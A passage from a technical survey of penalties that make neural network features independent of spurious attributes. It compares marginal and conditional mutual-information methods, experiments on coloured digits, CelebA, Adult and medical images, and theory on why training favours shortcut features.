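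Funke and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks by shuffling features. Their encoder produces a separate block of features for each attribute, and a linear classifier on each block predicts that attribute. For photographs labelled by sex and by whether the person is smiling, training works as follows:

1. Select the images in the batch that share one value of one label, such as all the smiling people.
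2. Keep each image's smile block and sex block together as a real pair.
3. Make shuffled pairs by combining the smile block of one smiling person with the sex block of another.
4. Train a discriminator, which also receives the label value, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones.
5. Train the encoder to classify both attributes and to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.
6. Repeat for the other values and the other label.

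If the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the two blocks are independent among people who share that label value. A discriminator can also fail because it is weak, like the adversaries described earlier.

The marginal version differs only in shuffling across the whole batch. Suppose most men in the data smile and most women do not. Shuffling creates many pairs that combine a smile with a female face, which are rare among real pairs. A discriminator can detect them even if each block encodes only its own attribute. The encoder can remove this clue only by making a block less accurate or by mixing in the other attribute. Shuffling only among smiling people keeps the proportions of men and women the same in real and shuffled pairs, so the clue never arises.

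They tested this on CelebA photographs, sampled so that sex and smiling had a correlation of 0.8, which is equivalent to r = 0.9 if both attributes are balanced. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group on held-out images with the same correlation.

| Group | Frequency in training | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not smiling | Common | 4% | 24% | 9% |
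| Men, smiling | Common | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women, smiling | Rare | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men, not smiling | Rare | 49% | 26% | 25% |

On non-smiling men, both penalties cut the error roughly in half, so a test on that group alone would show no difference between them. But the marginal penalty raised errors on the common groups nearly sixfold. The network then did worse on the common groups than on the rare ones taken together, as we would expect if it were using the correlation in reverse. The marginal solution in the linear example similarly exaggerates disagreement between the two measurements and plays down agreement, multiplying their difference by 1.53 and their sum by only 0.61.

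With the four groups weighted equally, the average error was 22.8 percent with no penalty, 22.3 percent with the marginal penalty and 15.5 percent with the conditional penalty. The marginal penalty mostly moved errors from one set of people to another. The conditional penalty reduced the average error, but the network was still more than twice as likely to be wrong on the rare groups.

The method requires discrete labels and takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. It can use partly labelled data, because shuffling examples within one label value does not require the other label. When Funke and colleagues reduced the labels from 10,260 per attribute to as few as 513, the conditional penalty still did better than the alternatives when the correlation changed.

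### Penalising the attribute or a block of features

Funke and colleagues' method penalizes dependence between two blocks of features, once with the target held fixed and once with the attribute held fixed, rather than penalizing I(Z;A|Y). If the attribute block determines the attribute exactly, making the blocks independent within each class also makes the target block independent of the attribute within each class. If the attribute block is inaccurate, the target block can retain information about the attribute that the penalty does not detect.

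Other methods penalise I(Z;A|Y) directly and need no attribute block. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;A|Y). They avoid estimating a conditional quantity by using the identity

I(Z;A|Y) = I(A;{Z,Y}) − I(A;Y).

The last term depends only on the data, so it is enough to reduce the dependence between the attribute and the pair of features and label. The method measures that dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that compares similarities between examples and needs no second network.

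Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, use the same identity but estimate the joint term with MINE. They condition on the label for a causal reason. Some shared context influences both the label and the attribute, so features can depend on the attribute in two ways. The attribute may change the image directly, or the context may link the attribute to the label, which also changes the image. Any network that learns the label will show the second kind of dependence. Holding the label fixed removes it and leaves only the direct kind.

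They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with sex as the attribute, and compared their penalty with Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses. The worst group is the combination of hair colour and sex on which the network is least accurate.

| Training | Estimated I(Z;A\|Y) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% | 95.1% |
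| Ordinary with penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% | 94.5% |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% | 94.0% |

The penalty helped in both cases and reduced average accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, where researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3 to 72.2 percent. But on blond hair, Group DRO did better than the penalty alone, even though it left almost all the dependence in place. Seo and colleagues suggest that Group DRO adjusts how the final layer uses the features. They also found that retraining only the final layer of an ordinary network, with the classes rebalanced, raised its worst-group accuracy by 19 points. A large improvement therefore does not require a low I(Z;A|Y).

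Continuous attributes, such as age, are harder to condition on. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and Li, 2022) handles them with a regression, fitted before training, that predicts the attribute, or nonlinear functions of it, from the label. During training, the method makes the features independent of the residuals, the part of the attribute that the label does not predict. Earlier measures of conditional dependence needed several regressions at every training step, which made them slower and less accurate.

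### How the data arose decides which independence is right

The arguments so far favour conditioning on the label, but they assume that the intended feature reflects the label. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show that the right independence condition depends on the causal structure behind the data. They want predictions to stay the same when the attribute and everything it affects in the input change, but nothing else does. They work out which statistical independence such a predictor must satisfy on ordinary data, because most of these altered inputs can't be observed.

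If the label causes the input, an invariant predictor is independent of the attribute within each class. For example, a film critic's opinion determines what the review says, so a model meant to predict the star rating while ignoring genre needs the conditional penalty. Handwritten digits have this structure, and so do X-rays, because the disease changes the image.

The input can also cause the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, and a model that predicts the votes might have to ignore whether the review is positive. If sentiment and votes are correlated because a hidden factor affects both, such as book buyers being more cheerful and more generous with their votes, an invariant predictor is independent of sentiment overall, so the marginal penalty is correct. If the correlation instead comes from how the data was selected, and is purely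 spurious, the conditional penalty is correct again.

Veitch and colleagues say the two conditions are generally incompatible, and they tested what happens when the penalty does not match the data. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews and compared the distributions of its predictions across attribute values. In one task, the label was whether the product was clothing, which influences the text, and the attribute was the review's sentiment. They swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed. The conditional penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the marginal penalty made it more sensitive than no penalty did. In another task, on helpfulness, the marginal penalty gave the most robust accuracy when the correlation changed.

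A third test used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts the other. Words such as "not" are much more common in the contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but the marginal penalty did not improve it.

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of penalty matters, but the review tasks provide little evidence about strong shortcuts. In training, the attribute matched the label in 30 percent of the reviews, so it carried only 0.12 bits of information about the label, the same as if they had matched in 70 percent. The independence conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy them and still respond to the attribute in individual cases.

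Researchers still use marginal penalties in settings where, according to this analysis, they should use conditional ones. For example, disease affects the medical images that Müller and Berens study, but the MINE penalty in their benchmark reduces the dependence between the disease and confounder blocks without holding the disease fixed.

Conditioning on the label can also fail for the same reason as a marginal penalty, but within a class. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, consider classes that contain distinct kinds of example. If the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, the class "even" contains five different digits. Suppose the eights are mostly red and the twos mostly blue. Features that identify the digit then help predict colour within the class, so the conditional penalty discourages them, even though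 identifying the digit is the natural way to judge whether it is even.

They built such a dataset and tested on digits with the correlations reversed. Accuracy was 79.2 percent with ordinary training, 56.9 percent with a marginal penalty and 58.5 percent with Funke and colleagues' conditional penalty. Since there were two classes, accuracy with either penalty was close to that of guessing. Hu and Chen reached 85.2 percent by grouping the images within each class during training and conditioning on the groups.

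They designed the data to expose this weakness, so the size of the drop may not be typical. On four sets of sensor recordings of human activities and machine faults, with natural correlations, the conditional penalty scored between 0.6 points below ordinary training and 6.1 points above it. The marginal penalty did better than the conditional one on three of the four sets. The theoretical advantage of conditioning on the label alone is hard to see in these data.

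### When the label fixes the attribute

The conditional mutual information I(Z;A|Y) cannot exceed H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the label is known. If each class contains only one attribute value, H(A|Y) is zero. The penalty is then zero for every representation, even one that encodes only colour, so it has no effect on training.

The implementations reach this limit in different ways. Galstyan and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both use a joint term that becomes constant if measured exactly, because the label already reveals the attribute. In Pogodin and colleagues' method, an accurate regression leaves no residuals. Funke and colleagues' penalty does not vanish entirely, because two blocks can still share other variation within a class, such as the slant of a digit. But both blocks could encode only colour, which would be constant within each class, so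 real and shuffled pairs would look the same.

When r = 1, a marginal penalty lowers the scores of shape and colour by the same amount, and a conditional penalty lowers neither score. Neither penalty therefore makes training favour shape over colour.

Just short of this point, the conditional penalty has an effect in principle but very little data to work with, because, like BiasCon, it needs bias-conflicting images in the batch. The table shows how often a random batch contains at least one such image, for three batch sizes. Funke and colleagues used batches of 100 on CelebA, and Seo and colleagues used 256.

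| r | Largest possible penalty H(A\|Y), bits | Batch of 32 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 28% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 3% | 10% | 23% |

At r = 0.99, nearly three in four batches of 32 contain no conflicting image. Every class in such a batch has a single colour, so shuffling within a class leaves colour unchanged. Larger batches help, but only if the data contains some conflicting images. Veitch and colleagues' theory has a similar limit. They prove that the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss across changed correlations, but one condition is that every attribute value in the data occurs with at least two different labels.

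Two different kinds of uncertainty are involved here, and the two-feature example hides the difference because both equal h(r). The theorem of Li and colleagues depends on H(Y|A), the uncertainty about the label given the attribute. The conditional penalty depends on H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the attribute given the label. For any attribute and any intended feature that always matches the label, the intended feature's lead over the attribute is

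H(Y|A) + λ H(A|Y).

The second term can be large even under extreme bias, provided that each class contains several attribute values.

Galstyan and colleagues tested such a case. They coloured images of the digits 5, 6 and 9, giving each digit its own two colours, so colour determined the digit but knowing the digit still left one bit of uncertainty about colour. With the conditional penalty, the network first learned to classify digits about equally well in their usual colours, in new colours and in the colours of other digits, with accuracy of up to 95 percent. Later in training, it usually began to rely on colour, and accuracy fell on digits in new or swapped colours. A strong penalty combined with a low learning rate prevented this for all 100 passes through the data.

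The late decline fits the theory. A feature that records the exact colour incurs the conditional penalty, but one that records only which digit's pair of colours the colour belongs to is constant within each class, so it incurs none. This second feature is a pure shortcut, yet it scores exactly as well as shape. The network may have learned shape first because the colours were random and only the labels connected the two in each pair.

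A marginal version of the penalty eventually worked about as well, but accuracy took up to 30 passes to exceed 90 percent. Exact independence would have left no information about the digit, and the network learned to classify only as the classification loss began to outweigh the penalty.

Deciding when to stop training was the harder problem. When Galstyan and colleagues chose the network that did best on digits in the training colours, it scored 100 percent on the training colours, 79.8 percent on new colours and 34.3 percent on swapped colours. When they chose by accuracy on new colours, the scores were 96.0, 96.4 and 95.9 percent. The penalty produced a network that ignored colour, but they could identify it only with images that broke the training correlation.

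## Experiments that raise the correlation until the attribute fixes the label

Early tests of these penalties on coloured digits used only colour variances between 0.02 and 0.05. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero, where every image of a given digit has the same colour, and ran similar experiments on photographs and census records. Their results are the main evidence on how existing methods behave as the attribute comes closer to determining the label.

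### Coloured digits with almost no variation in colour

One experiment trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 coloured digits and tested it on 10,000 digits with random colours. It compared ordinary training with four methods: Kim and colleagues' adversarial penalty, Ragonesi and colleagues' MINE penalty, CSAD and EnD. The experiment was repeated 15 times at each of 27 colour variances.

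All four methods clearly beat ordinary training at variances of 0.02 and above. Below that, their accuracy fell steeply, to near chance at zero. Li and colleagues define a method's breaking point as the weakest bias at which it no longer differs significantly from ordinary training. They found it with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of results, at a significance level of 0.05.

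| Method | Breaking point (colour variance) | p-value there | p-value 0.001 higher | p-value 0.002 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Ragonesi and colleagues | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.540 | 0.960 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.436 | 0.990 |
| EnD | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Methods that perform similarly under a moderate bias can therefore start to fail at different bias strengths. Li and colleagues give EnD and Kim and colleagues' method as an example.

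The test does not quite match the definition. Its null hypothesis is that the method is better than ordinary training, and the breaking point is the largest variance at which the test rejects this. A rejection suggests that the method is worse, not that the two are equal. All 34 p-values at or below the breaking points are under 0.05, whereas methods that matched ordinary training would have produced about two p-values that low. Taken at face value, these results mean that the penalties did slightly worse than no penalty once the bias was strong enough.

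The p-values are also hard to reproduce. A one-sided test comparing 15 runs with 15 others can give only two values between 0.01 and 0.05 (0.013 and 0.038), but the published results include 18 different values in that range, so the calculation must have differed from the description. This hardly affects the overall finding, because each method goes from a p-value below 0.05 to one above 0.95 within a 0.002 change in variance, and the accuracy curves show the same sharp decline.

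Colour variance is only an indirect measure of bias strength. Suppose two digits have central colours 0.5 apart, on a scale where each colour channel runs from 0 to 1 and varies independently. The best classifier that uses only colour would confuse them 4 percent of the time at a variance of 0.02 and 0.1 percent of the time at 0.007. If the colours are only 0.25 apart, the error rates are 19 and 7 percent. The breaking points for digits therefore can't be compared directly with those for other datasets.

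### Removing the exceptions from CelebA and Adult

For CelebA, the target was blond hair and the attribute was sex. Bias-aligned images show blond women or non-blond men, and bias-conflicting images show blond men or non-blond women. Li and colleagues started with the original training set of 162,770 images, where H(Y|A) is 0.36 nats. Removing every conflicting image left 89,754 images and reduced H(Y|A) to zero. They also built 16 intermediate training sets by varying the number of conflicting images. The test set had 720 images, with equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and hair colour, so half of them were conflicting.

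For Adult, the target was high income and the attribute was again sex. They kept the training set at 7,076 records and replaced conflicting records with aligned ones, which lowered H(Y|A) from 0.69 nats to zero. They trained each network 5 times on CelebA and 25 times on Adult.

The table shows the results under extreme bias. Accuracies are percentages, and I(Z;A) is in nats.

| Method | CelebA, whole test set | CelebA, conflicting images | CelebA, I(Z;A) | Adult, conflicting records |
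|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 33.9 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 64.8 | 29.7 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| Domain-independent training | 66.8 | 33.9 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Learning from Failure | 64.4 | 30.5 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| EnD | 66.5 | 31.3 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| CSAD | 63.2 | 29.1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| Bias-contrastive learning | 65.3 | 33.4 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Random guessing would be right half the time. An accuracy of 33.9 percent on conflicting images means the network gave the answer suggested by the person's sex about two thirds of the time. On Adult, it did so about 99 percent of the time. None of the six methods improved meaningfully on ordinary training.

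The difference between the datasets probably reflects how easily a network can learn the intended features. Hair colour is visible in a photograph, so a network can learn to recognise it to some extent even when sex alone would predict the label. Census records predict income only loosely, so a network that can infer sex from a record gains almost nothing from the rest of the record.

Small differences between the methods mean little, because with 360 conflicting images the sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points. The two CelebA accuracies for EnD cannot come from the same set of predictions, because together they imply an accuracy of 101.7 percent on the aligned images.

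The failure under extreme bias extends beyond blond hair. *SABAF*, the extended paper by Li and colleagues, reports results averaged over 23 CelebA targets. With the original training data, the six methods scored between 75.0 and 77.8 percent on conflicting images, compared with 71.9 percent for ordinary training. Without conflicting images in the training data, they scored between 18.8 and 22.2 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for ordinary training.

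Methods that don't penalize mutual information can fail in the same way. *SABAF* also covers four methods that use generative networks to create extra training images with altered attributes. For blond hair, training on the original data with these methods raised accuracy on conflicting images from 52.5 percent to between 79.8 and 85.5 percent. When the training data had no conflicting images, they scored between 31.5 and 33.7 percent, slightly below ordinary training. Some of these methods learn how to alter an image by comparing aligned and conflicting examples, so they fail when one kind is missing.

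### How few exceptions the methods needed

The CelebA breaking points in *SABAF* suggest that existing methods work under stronger bias than the original study's abstract implies by describing them as effective only when the bias is "relatively weak". The breaking point was an H(Y|A) of 0.0642 nats for EnD, 0.0365 for Kim and colleagues' method, and 0.0204 for the other four.

This part of the experiment kept the aligned images fixed and used equal numbers of conflicting images from each sex, so we can convert the entropies back into counts. A value of 0.0204 corresponds to about 280 conflicting images in a training set of 90,000, or 0.3 percent. This was the smallest nonzero number that Li and colleagues tried. At the next step, with about 560, four of the six methods beat ordinary training. EnD, the weakest by this measure, failed with about 1,110 but succeeded with about 1,390.

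A breaking point shows whether a gain is detectable, but not how large it is. *SABAF* also reports the area under each accuracy curve, and dividing this by the range of H(Y|A) gives the average accuracy over the whole experiment. On conflicting CelebA images, ordinary training averaged 49 percent and the six methods between 61 and 68 percent. On Adult, ordinary training averaged 40 percent and the methods between 44 and 47 percent. The gains were substantial on CelebA but modest on Adult, even though the averages include settings with weaker bias.

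### The three phases and their explanation

Li and colleagues divide the CelebA and Adult results into three phases, from the strongest bias to the weakest. Below the breaking point, I(Z;A) is about as high as with ordinary training, and accuracy is no better. Around the breaking point, I(Z;A) begins to fall. Beyond it, I(Z;A) falls further below its value for ordinary training, and accuracy rises towards its maximum.

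They attribute the first phase to a conflict between accuracy and removing the attribute. They think training favours accuracy because the objectives give it more weight. The two aims conflict less as H(Y|A) grows.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments did not vary the weights to test it. *SABAF* offers another conjecture, that a penalty may remove any information the classifier is not yet using. Early in training the classifier uses only a few features, so the penalty could remove shape before the classifier has learned to rely on it, leaving training stuck with a poor solution.

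The two conjectures imply opposite advice about λ. A larger λ should help if accuracy outweighs the penalty, but it should hurt if the penalty removes useful features too early. In that case, it might be better to introduce the penalty gradually.

Trying several values of λ at each bias strength could help decide between them. Li and colleagues instead used the settings from the original papers, which were chosen for weaker biases. Retuning would probably help some methods more than others. Under a strong bias, the usable range of λ is narrow for a marginal penalty but not for a conditional one, so losses that compare images within a class, such as EnD's entangling term, may benefit more.

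Batch size may matter as well. Li and colleagues report a batch size of 32 for all their experiments. With 280 conflicting images among 90,000, about nine in ten random batches of that size contain none. In those batches, EnD's entangling term has no pairs to compare, and an estimator such as MINE has almost no evidence for separating the attribute from the label.

A fair test would also have to tune ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared bias-mitigation methods on seven datasets and found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat these methods. Retuning could therefore move the breaking points in either direction. It would be unlikely to make the penalties work under extreme bias, where no value of λ makes the objective favour the intended feature over an equally predictive shortcut.

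### Why I(Z;A) on the training data is poor evidence

Li and colleagues estimated I(Z;A) on the biased training set, where everyone with blond hair is a woman and everyone else is a man. Features that describe only hair colour therefore predict sex perfectly in that set, so the high values of I(Z;A) under extreme bias do not show that every method kept the shortcut.

The published counts confirm this. About 24 percent of the 118,165 pictures of women in CelebA show blond hair, which is roughly 28,400 pictures. About 98 percent of the 84,434 pictures of men do not, which is roughly 82,700. If only these pictures remain, women make up 25.5 percent of the total, and the entropy of sex is

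−0.255 ln 0.255 − 0.745 ln 0.745 = 0.57 nats.

This is the largest value I(Z;A) can take, and Li and colleagues report it for ordinary training. Any features that separate the two classes perfectly will reach it, whether they describe hair, sex or both. On Adult, the two remaining groups are equally large, so the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ordinary training and all six methods reached this maximum.

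The same problem affects the rest of the experiment until the bias becomes much weaker. The table compares features that describe only hair colour with features that also reveal sex exactly. The values are calculated from the published entropies, rates and sizes of the training sets.

| H(Y\|A), nats | Conflicting images | Share of training set | I(Z;A), hair colour only | I(Z;A), hair colour and sex |
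|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.0204 | 280 | 0.3% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.0365 | 560 | 0.6% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.0642 | 1,110 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.13 | 2,800 | 3% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.36 | 73,016 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.68 |

At the breaking point of 0.0204, I(Z;A) would be only 0.02 nats lower for features that describe only hair colour than for features that record sex exactly. This difference would be hard to detect, because the standard deviations of the I(Z;A) estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.07 nats under extreme bias. A method that worked perfectly could therefore look much like the failures in the first phase. I(Z;A) would also fall as the bias weakened, even if the features described only hair colour throughout. The measure becomes useful when the bias is close to that of the original data, where the two kinds of features differ by 0.62 nats.

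Li and colleagues also see a trade-off in the extreme-bias results for CelebA, where methods that lowered I(Z;A) tended to lose accuracy. The reductions were only 0.01 or 0.02 nats, which in most cases is within the spread between runs. Learning from Failure lost accuracy without reducing I(Z;A) at all.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in privacy research in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They removed attributes from the features of pretrained image models using LEACE, a method that gives both attribute groups the same average features. They measured how well a new classifier could recover the attribute, first across everyone and then only among people with the same label. Over 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the gap between the two measurements grew as the label and the attribute became more strongly associated. The measurement across everyone includes what the classifier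 can infer about the attribute from the label.

That measurement can also make removal look more successful than it was. He et al. studied 19,237 chest X-rays in which the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect tubes from the image features among patients with the same diagnosis. Across all patients, a classifier using those features predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did (AUROC of about 0.89). On its own, that result would suggest that the features contained no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

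Under extreme bias, comparing people with the same label would not solve the problem, because each class contains only one attribute value. It is better to measure I(Z;A) on data where the label and attribute are unrelated. Parikh and colleagues point out that whether a classifier can recover an attribute from a model's features depends on the evaluation data as well as the model. They trained a model to produce features that were marginally independent of the attribute, using data where both groups had the same rate of positive labels. They then tested the model, unchanged, on data with increasingly different rates, and its demographic-parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

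Accuracy on conflicting images avoids this difficulty, because hair colour and sex suggest different answers there. It also shows what the classifier uses, not just what its features contain. The evidence that the methods failed under extreme bias is therefore their accuracy of 29 to 34 percent on CelebA and about 1 percent on Adult.

### Why ordinary training prefers the shortcut

In the two-feature example, shape has a lower classification loss than colour whenever r is below 1, even without a penalty. Yet networks often learn the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a simple setting.

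Each input is a list of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label with probability r, and the rest are random noise. The shortcut is easier for the network to learn because it is a single value, whereas the correct rule combines two values that are uninformative on their own.

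The theorem covers a two-layer network with ReLU units, trained by stochastic gradient descent with the logistic loss. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise a fixed training set. The main assumptions are:

- The share of bias-conflicting examples, 1 − r, is much smaller than 1/log d.
- The initial weights and the learning rate η are small.
- The network is wide enough, and the batches are large compared with d.

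After a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, or slightly fewer with larger initial weights, the network almost certainly gets nearly all aligned examples right and nearly all conflicting ones wrong. The probability that this fails and the fraction of exceptions both shrink faster than a fixed power of 1/d. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network could learn XOR from about this much data.

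In the proof, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow geometrically at first, but the shortcut has a large head start. The network soon classifies aligned examples correctly by a wide margin, and the logistic loss then produces very small gradients for them. Conflicting examples still produce large gradients, but they are too rare to have much effect. The XOR weights therefore almost stop growing before the network has learned the rule.

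LaBonte and Muthukumar call this the case of maximally strong correlation, but it only requires the share of conflicting examples to approach zero as d grows, so r can be below 1. The theorem does not give a threshold for any particular d. In simulations with 100 values per input, the shortcut dominated when 10 percent of examples were conflicting. With a larger share, some units learned XOR later in training while others kept the shortcut.

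They also analyse a simplified version with one unit and a fixed r. Once the shortcut weight has settled, the XOR weight grows at the rate

2r(1 − r) ln[r/(1 − r)].

With an initial XOR weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, their formula implies that XOR overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps at r = 0.9, 1,200 at r = 0.99 and 8,100 at r = 0.999. The calculation ignores some interactions between the weights, so the relative times matter more than the exact numbers. These times suggest that a fixed number of training steps could produce something like a breaking point, because training may end before the network learns the intended feature.

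The theorem supports Li and colleagues' explanation for the decline of ordinary training, but it concerns training without a penalty, so it does not prove that penalised training must fail in the same way. It also assumes that the intended feature is harder to learn than the shortcut.

A simpler model shows how much this assumption matters. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a linear classifier receives two inputs: the label multiplied by a strength β_c, and the attribute multiplied by a strength β_s. Its behaviour changes when

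β_s(2r − 1) > β_c.

If all weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first gradients for the shortcut and the intended feature. A shortcut twice as strong as the intended feature therefore gets the larger gradient once r exceeds 0.75. If the shortcut is only 10 percent stronger, r has to exceed about 0.95. If the two are equally strong, the shortcut never gets the larger gradient.

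### Later experiments with rising correlation

No independent group appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiments with the same methods. *SABAF* reuses the original results for existing methods, so it is not a replication. The closest later studies test new methods and report worst-group accuracy.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces POTER, which reweights training examples. On coloured digits, reducing the share of conflicting examples from 20 to 1 percent lowered its worst-group accuracy only from 98.4 to 95.1 percent. This is a strong result, but the experiment did not test shares below 1 percent, and at 1 percent five of the six older methods still beat ordinary training on CelebA.

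*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) goes further by removing whole groups from the training data. Its method, SCER, reached 59.6 percent accuracy on the worst group, well above the other methods compared. However, a missing group does not always mean extreme bias. If a training set had no blond men but included women with and without blond hair, sex would not determine hair colour, and a network could still learn to recognise blond hair from the images of women.

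## Results where penalties still help at very strong correlation

Penalties failed on CelebA and Adult when correlations were very strong, but other studies of such correlations found that they helped. In 2018 Kim and colleagues reported gains on photographs in which the shortcut attribute determined the label throughout the training set. Later studies found large gains when 95 to 99.9 percent of the training examples were bias-aligned.

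### Dogs, cats and faces

Kim and colleagues sorted a public collection of dog and cat photographs by the colour of the animal and left out ambiguous animals such as Dalmatians. One training set had 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other had 6,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats. They trained a network on one set and tested it on the other, so every test image had the opposite pairing of colour and species from the training images.

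They did the same with celebrity faces, predicting gender with age as the attribute. One set had 36,004 images of women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, and the other had 16,800 images of older women and younger men. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the reversed set.

| Method | Trained on bright dogs, dark cats | Trained on dark dogs, bright cats | Trained on young women, older men | Trained on older women, young men |
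|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.6 | 78.1 | – | – |
| BlindEye's confusion loss | 85.3 | 78.1 | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' full method | 90.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 64.2 |

A network that used only colour would get every reversed image wrong. The ordinarily trained network got 75.0 percent of them right, so it must already have recognised most of the animals by other features. Kim and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the animals, gradient reversal and the confusion loss each produced more than half of the full method's gain when used alone, so the improvement does not depend on one particular loss.

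The gains on faces were smaller, and even with the penalty the network misclassified about a third of the reversed images. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because age and gender are not independent features of a face, so removing one also removes some of the other. An animal's colour, by contrast, is unrelated to its species, so removing colour doesn't remove information about species.

### A benchmark on medical images

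The most detailed positive evidence comes from Müller and Berens, who compared several methods on three datasets:

- **Digits:** the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the attribute was thin or thick handwriting.
- **Chest radiographs:** the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in images from the CheXpert collection, and the attribute was the patient's sex.
- **Retinal scans:** the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the attribute was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

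The training images were sampled so that both labels were balanced and 95 percent of the images were bias-aligned. The data therefore match the two-feature example at r = 0.95, where the attribute carries 0.71 bits of information about the target. The encoder reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the target and two for predicting the attribute, and the penalties acted on the dependence between the two pairs. The adversary instead acted on a single representation shared by both tasks. The networks for the two medical datasets started without pretrained weights.

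The comparison also included rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations of target and attribute to weaken the correlation. The main test reversed the correlation, so 95 percent of the test images were bias-conflicting. The first three columns of the table give AUROC on that test, multiplied by 100, so chance is 50 and a classifier that used only the attribute would score 5.

The last three columns show how often a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the attribute from the features meant for the target. Müller and Berens measured this on test images where target and attribute were unrelated, so 50 percent means the features revealed nothing about the attribute.

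| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, chest | AUROC, retina | Attribute recovered, digits | Attribute recovered, chest | Attribute recovered, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversary | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64% | 76% | 77% |
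| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98% | 60% | 96% |

MINE did very well on all three datasets without rebalancing. On the radiographs, it raised AUROC on reversed data from 46 to 85 and left almost no usable information about sex in the target features. It also raised AUROC on the ordinary CheXpert test set from 79 to 88, so the gain on reversed data did not make predictions worse for typical patients.

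Rebalancing did almost as well on the radiographs, at 84. The standard deviations over five training runs were 3 points for MINE and 5 for rebalancing, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. Müller and Berens conclude that the best methods combine rebalancing with a penalty and do better than rebalancing alone. The clearest support comes from the retinal scans, where distance correlation with rebalancing reached 98 and rebalancing alone reached 90. On the radiographs, the evidence that the penalty added anything comes from the features, not the predictions.

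The rebalanced networks again show that a classifier can stop relying on an attribute while its features still encode it. On the digits, rebalancing raised AUROC on reversed data from 88 to 97, even though stroke thickness could be recovered slightly more often from the rebalanced networks' features than from those of ordinarily trained networks.

### Distance correlation and maximum mean discrepancy

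Distance correlation tests whether images that are far apart in one set of features also tend to be far apart in another. For a batch of N images with features u and v:

1. Calculate the distance between the u features of every two images i and j.
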